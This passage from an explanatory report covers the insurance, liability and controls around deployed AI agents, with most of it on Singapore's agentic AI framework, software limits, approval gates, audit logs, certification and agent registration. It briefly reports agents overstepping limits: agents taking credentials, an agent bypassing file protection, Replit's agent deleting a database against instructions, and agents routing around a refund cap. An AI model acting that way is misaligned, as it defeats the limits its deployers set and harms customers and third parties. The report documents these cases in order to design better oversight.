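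Anthropic made a similar point about its own insurance. It wrote that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any "single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warned that its existing policies may not provide "sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Liberty's head of cyber insurance called the warning "a signal" (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is "a signal"*).

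Most errors that deployers have suffered so far are unlike the faulty update. In Lim and Neo's tests, for example, agents on the same model took a colleague's credential only occasionally. A shared disposition like this produces a small, steady number of claims from different companies, which insurers can handle if they know the rate, but they may not. If the true chance of a loss were 3 per cent a year rather than 1 per cent, all 1,000 policies would be underpriced, and the insurer would lose about $40 million a year until it noticed.

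Exclusions protect the insurer against both problems but leave the deployer with nearly the whole loss, because it has usually already accepted a low cap on its vendor's liability. If the deployer cannot pay, the hotels in the example go without compensation. A blanket exclusion also removes cover for small, isolated mistakes like the wrong bereavement fare, which do not threaten an insurer's solvency.

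Insurers have a less drastic option, which they already use for floods and hurricanes. They limit how much they insure in any one area and buy reinsurance for part of what they do insure. For agents, they could set limits by underlying model instead of by area. An insurer could cover each deployer for ordinary errors, cap its total payout for claims caused by the same fault in the same model, and stop selling cover for a model once it had insured enough of that model's users. Deployers would have to tell their insurer which model they use and report every change. Even then, a very widespread failure would leave some of them with losses that weren't fully covered.

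## Controls on what an agent may do: Singapore's framework

A deployer with a low cap on its vendor's liability and an AI exclusion in its insurance will pay for most of its agent's mistakes, so it has good reason to prevent them. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, has published advice on how to do this in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement of the first version in January, calls the framework the first comprehensive guide of its kind for companies. IMDA released version 1.5 in May after comments from more than 60 companies, some of which contributed case studies of their own agents. The case studies show how a control works, but they are weak evidence of how well it works, because the companies chose what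 to report.

### What the framework asks of deployers

Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out. The framework covers companies that buy agents as well as those that build them. It has four parts:

1. Assess and limit the risks in advance. The deployer decides whether a task suits an agent at all, and restricts the tools, data and systems the agent can reach.
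2. Make people accountable. The deployer divides responsibility among managers, product teams, security staff and users, settles the vendor's obligations by contract, and decides which actions need a person's approval.
3. Use technical controls. The deployer builds limits into the software, tests the agent before launch, releases it gradually and monitors it afterwards.
4. Help users act responsibly. The deployer tells people that they are dealing with an agent, what it may do and whom to contact if it goes wrong, and trains employees who work with it.

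One suggestion under the fourth heading is to ask users to "double-check all information provided by the agent". That is sensible advice for an employee, but it would probably not protect a company from its customers' claims. The tribunal in Moffatt's case did not accept that customers should have to check one part of Air Canada's website against another.

IMDA tells deployers to assess risk by considering how bad an error would be and how likely it is. An error is worse if the agent can change data as well as read it, or if nobody can undo the action. It is more likely if the task is complex or the agent chooses its own steps. Dayos, a business software company, scored its internal IT requests on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60 per cent of requests alone, including password resets, and a reviewer later checks a sample.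 For another 30 per cent, such as failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a repair and an engineer approves it. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

Dayos classes a password reset as fully reversible. But if the agent gives the new password to an impostor, the impostor may copy files before anyone notices. A deployer therefore has to consider whether it could undo an action's consequences as well as the action itself.

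### A rule in the prompt and a limit in software

In the coffee machine example, the 30-day refund rule was only text in the system prompt, so it made a late refund less likely but could not prevent one. Suppose the shop moves the rule into the refund tool. The model still requests $180, but the software looks up the delivery date, calculates that 41 days have passed and rejects the request. A customer's pleading or an instruction to "keep going" might sway the model, but it would not change that calculation.

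IMDA therefore advises deployers to prefer fixed software limits, especially for riskier actions. In its advice on OpenClaw, the software that MJ Rathbun ran on, IMDA warns that agents may bypass or "forget" rules written in a prompt.

Written rules have had uneven effects in experiments. Stating the limits in the prompt stopped Claude Code's unrequested actions in one benchmark, but one of Lim and Neo's three models still bypassed file protection after a written ban, and the agents in Lee and colleagues' office tasks often broke a written rule. A working cap of $200 blocks every refund above $200, so it is more useful to measure the harm that happens below the cap or by another route. IMDA cites no experiment that tests the same rule first in a prompt and then in software. Such a test would have to count completed tasks as well as violations, because a limit can also block legitimate work.

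An agent may also find a way around a software limit without intending any harm. If the refund tool rejects $180, the agent could issue two refunds of $90, or use another tool to give the customer $180 in store credit. The software has to add up everything the customer receives for the order across all tools. Some rules are too vague for a fixed test. No simple program can recognise every abusive message, for example, and IMDA accepts that another AI model may be the best filter for harmful content.

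The shop should also keep the rule in the prompt. Without it, the agent may promise a refund that the software then rejects, and the customer could rely on that promise as Moffatt did. The software should pass the request to a person instead of refusing it, because a customer whose machine was defective may have a legal right to a remedy after 41 days.

### Credentials, spending limits and contact limits

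A narrow credential lets an agent do only what its task requires. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to a responsible person or department, with permissions that expire and that the agent cannot pass on. The person who authorises the agent should not be able to give it more access than they have. PocketOS's agent, by contrast, found a token that allowed every command. Deployers can test whether access limits work. Knovel Engineering, a consultancy, used seven accounts to question a property developer's internal agent about business areas the account holders were not allowed to see. In one test, an employee with access only to property data asked indirectly about a hotel's revenue.

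An agent whose credential lets it make payments can still make an unreasonable one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes access control, which covers the data a system may reach, from "action control", which covers what it may do and applies at the moment of action. A spending limit is a simple form of action control.

Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses a digital credential to limit what its payroll agent may do. Each month the head of human resources signs the credential, which lists the employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims, and a ceiling on the total bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. Separate secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The hardware also stores salaries and account numbers and gives the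 agent only reference codes, so the agent has no such data to leak.

Suppose base salaries come to $400,000 and the margin is 5 per cent, so the ceiling is $420,000. If an error turns a $5,000 salary into $50,000, the total rises to $445,000 and the hardware blocks the transfer. But if the error adds only $500, the payment goes through. To catch small errors, the company also needs a limit on each employee's pay.

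Deployers can similarly limit whom an agent contacts. An agent that orders stock can be set up to write only to approved suppliers. A sales agent has to reach new people, so its deployer could instead limit the number of new contacts per day and block messages to anyone who has refused contact. With a limit of 50 new addresses a day, the agent that emailed job seekers in Bottleneck Labs' experiment could have reached at most 150 people in 72 hours, out of about 780 whose addresses it had collected. Companies can also restrict agents built into software they buy. The drug company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, confines such agents by default to the vendor's own product, because vendors may not have tested what happens when their agents act on other systems.

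### Approval gates and tired reviewers

An approval gate makes sense for actions that are high-stakes or hard to reverse. IMDA mentions deleting data, sending messages and making payments. It also includes unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, may read files freely but needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts for one session. Users can permanently approve a type of command, but the software requests approval again if the agent later adds something suspicious to it. CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language so that users know what they are approving. Some platforms require gates when a company builds an agent. UiPath's *May 2026* (2026) describes a setting that prevents staff from publishing an agent without a defined approval point.

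A hypothetical example shows how much an approval requirement can save. An agent handles 10,000 refund requests and wrongly grants 1 per cent of them, 90 at $50 and 10 at $2,000, for a loss of $24,500. The company then requires approval for refunds above $200. If this affects 500 requests and each review costs $5, the reviews cost $2,500 in total.

| Arrangement | Wrong refunds paid | Cost of review | Total |
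|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | $24,500 | $0 | $24,500 |
| Reviewers catch 8 of the 10 large errors | $8,500 | $2,500 | $11,000 |
| Tired reviewers catch 2 of the 10 | $20,500 | $2,500 | $23,000 |

The gate covers its cost only if reviewers catch at least two large errors. Reviewing all 10,000 requests would cost $50,000, about twice the loss it was meant to prevent. The gate also does not help customers whose refunds the agent wrongly refuses, since those requests never reach a reviewer.

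Reviewers get tired because the agent is usually right. In this example, 490 of the 500 requests they see are correct, so they learn to expect the next one to be correct too. In Anthropic's study, 13.6 per cent of testers rejected a dangerous command. If refund staff did no better, they would stop an average of 1.36 large errors, worth $2,720, and the gate would save the company just $220. The study concerned coding, so refund staff may do better or worse.

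IMDA suggests detecting this problem by tracking how quickly reviewers decide and how often they reject or change what the agent proposes. The rejection rate is hard to interpret by itself. Attentive reviewers who catch eight errors reject 1.6 per cent of the requests, and tired ones who catch two reject 0.4 per cent. But if the agent improved and made only two large errors, attentive reviewers would also reject 0.4 per cent. A company could tell tired reviewers from a better agent by occasionally inserting a request it knows to be wrong, as Anthropic's researchers did.

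It can also ask its reviewers to decide less often. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, found that constant approval requests burdened people supervising coding agents, so it let them run the agents in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where some commands need no approval. For the riskiest actions, IMDA suggests requiring a written reason for each decision, and it recommends that systems refuse an action if no reviewer is available. Blycha and colleagues propose limiting how often an agent may ask for approval. An agent that exceeded the limit would lose some of its authority or need a second approver.

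### Approved answers and handover to a person

An agent that answers questions about company policy can work from a set of approved documents. Software finds the relevant passage, the model answers from it, and a person takes over if there is none. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, built an agent that uses this method to fill in security questionnaires. Early versions gave wrong answers because the collection included expired policies and old questionnaires based on them. The company then labelled each document with its version, expiry date and topic, and had ordinary software select only the current ones.

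Another model then checks whether the evidence supports each answer, and a second test scores how closely the answer matches its sources. If an answer fails three times, the agent must stop. Cyber Sierra reports that the system cut a job of more than 100 hours to 15 minutes at a financial institution in Hong Kong, but the case study gives no error rate. Legal research tools that retrieve real documents still produce false statements, so showing customers the approved wording itself is safer for important rules.

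A handover works only if the agent recognises when to stop and someone can solve the problem. The agents tested by Chen and colleagues used up their budget far less often once they had a handover tool and permission to use it. IMDA asks deployers to give users a human contact for complaints and malfunctions. The contact needs the authority to correct a statement or reverse a payment, neither of which was possible through the Google address that received the Munich publishers' first complaint.

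### Logs and a way to stop the agent

An audit log should record what the agent received, which tools it called, what they returned and who approved each step. IMDA recommends keeping records that nobody can delete, and giving priority to risky actions because agents produce more logs than people can read. Software can watch for warning signs, such as repeated attempts to open a forbidden file, and pause the agent until a person reviews the activity. The log should also include actions that the software blocked. If a refund tool rejects 300 requests in a week, either the agent or the refund limit needs attention, even though no money was lost.

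To stop an agent, a deployer has to take away its ability to act, because the agent may ignore instructions. Replit's agent deleted a database despite an instruction to leave the software alone. If the deployer cancels the agent's credentials, other systems will reject its requests. The deployer must do the same for any helper agents the agent has started. IMDA also recommends having a fallback, and warns that employees may forget how to do work that agents have taken over. A company whose employees can no longer do the work might leave a faulty agent running because it has no other way to serve customers.

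Switching an agent off does not necessarily end the deployer's obligations. Blycha and colleagues explain that under the law of agency, a principal who has presented someone as authorised remains bound to outsiders who do not know that the authority has ended. Suppose a café's purchasing agent orders from the same coffee roaster every week. The café shuts the agent down on Monday morning, but a helper agent sends another order that afternoon. The roaster has no reason to doubt the order, so the café would probably have to honour it. A deployer that stops an agent should therefore tell the businesses that deal with that agent.

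### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

Customers and insurers cannot easily tell whether a company uses these controls. AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for a service that helps companies prepare for certification, lists 51 requirements with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. Auditors review a company's procedures once a year and test the agent at least every quarter. The British standards organisation BSI audits the procedures, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

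arc42's *AIUC-1* cautions that the standard is a commercial initiative from one small company. It is also backed by insurance, as Fini's *AIUC-1* explains, and this affects AIUC's incentives in two ways. Whoever pays claims has a reason to keep the standard strict, but a business that depends on companies seeking certificates has a reason not to fail too many of them. Using an outside auditor reduces the conflict without removing it, because AIUC still writes the requirements.

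A certificate may also cover an agent that has since changed. A vendor that switches to a new model the day after a quarterly test could run it for nearly three months before the next test. The deployer's settings also matter, since a support agent that passed its tests with a $50 refund limit is riskier at a shop that allows $5,000. AIUC appears to accept this. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, it recommended that reviews of high-risk AI reach a conclusion about each deployment and that companies update them. A buyer should therefore ask which model, tools and permissions the auditors tested. Claims data could eventually show whether certified agents cause smaller losses than uncertified ones, which would be better evidence than the number of controls.

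### Registering agents under machine-readable terms

Certification applies to companies that volunteer for it. In November 2026 Blycha and colleagues proposed registering every agent whose actions have legal consequences, much as countries register companies, vehicles and ships. They call their design the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. For the café's purchasing agent, it would work like this:

1. The café enters the agent in a register that is independent of AI companies and links the agent to the café as the responsible legal person. The public can look up the agent but does not see the owner's name.
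2. It writes the agent's terms in ordinary language and pairs them with clauses that software can check, such as "orders up to $2,000 from these three roasters".
3. Before each order, software attached to the agent compares the order with the terms. It allows the order, blocks it, refers it to a person, or asks a central system for missing information.
4. The roaster's software checks a signed credential that proves the agent's authority without revealing the café's other instructions.
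5. If the café withdraws the agent's authority, the credential stops working, along with those of any agents it has created.

A spending cap does not show the roaster whom the agent represents, and the proposal addresses that problem. Blycha and colleagues report that banks have begun blocking outside agents from customer accounts, partly because banks have no agreed standard for verifying what the customer authorised. Registration could also have helped Shambaugh trace the operator of the agent that attacked him, if GitHub had admitted only registered agents.

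That condition is also the plan's main weakness. Someone who wants to avoid responsibility can leave an agent unregistered, so the plan's benefit depends on how many websites and companies refuse to deal with unregistered agents. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge this and several other limits. Contracts between registered parties do not settle what an injured outsider can claim. A reviewer can still approve a request without reading it, although the system records who did so. The terms may also omit something important, so an agent could mislead customers while keeping to its price limit and its list of partners.

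The design also needs a full analysis of how it could fail, for example if a company forged its agent's records or two companies colluded. Labelling sources as trustworthy can also create a risk. Blycha and colleagues cite an experiment in which software presented every registered source as authoritative, which made a system more vulnerable to instructions hidden in those sources until researchers added further checks. Simulations comparing the architecture with existing controls have begun but have not yet produced results. The group also invites governments and companies to confidential commercial discussions about building the architecture, so it has an interest in the plan's adoption.

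Other proposals differ mainly in how they enforce the rules. Kevin Werbach has suggested several levels of registration, with the highest requiring a deposit that could compensate people after they are harmed, whereas the scheme of Blycha and colleagues is meant to block the harmful action beforehand. The EU already requires providers to register certain high-risk AI systems in a database, but registration does not include checks on what a system does afterwards. For a shop whose only worry is excessive refunds, a refund cap in the payment software would provide most of the protection at far lower cost.

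### Do controls reduce liability or create evidence?

A company accused of negligence needs to show that it took reasonable care, and its risk assessment, test results and approval records may be the best proof it has. Air Canada gave the tribunal no such evidence and lost. But the same documents can help the claimant. If a company rated an action as high-risk and then launched the agent without a gate on that action, its own assessment shows that it knew of the danger. Logs also preserve any bad instructions that people gave the agent. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has said that audit trails showed supposedly runaway systems doing what people had told them to do.

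Machine-readable terms would make some of this evidence more precise. Blycha and colleagues argue that a deployer could not credibly claim it had never considered an action if its own terms set out what the agent could and could not do. They limit the argument to disputes with people the deployer has dealt with. In a negligence claim by an outsider, the court would ask what a reasonable company should have foreseen, regardless of the terms.

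Blycha and colleagues discuss Kolt's concern that a company can benefit under agency law from having fewer controls, because a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control it has over the agent. This concern matters less while courts treat software as its user's instrument, because the user is then responsible either way. A company that neglects controls also risks falling below the standard of care, which rises as useful tools become available. Australian authorities have taken action against the bank Westpac and the casino company Crown for lacking adequate automated systems to monitor transactions. Singapore's framework is voluntary, but a claimant could cite it to show which precautions were known and practical.

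Controls that block an action are the safest legally, because they leave less harm to sue over. If the insulation company's dialling software had blocked the numbers of people who refused, it would have made no repeat calls. If a manager had instead seen a log of refusals and ignored it, the log could help claimants triple their damages. The company still needs records, because it has to prove that people consented to the first round of calls. Without that proof, its 2,000 first-round calls to people who then refused could cost it another $1 million.
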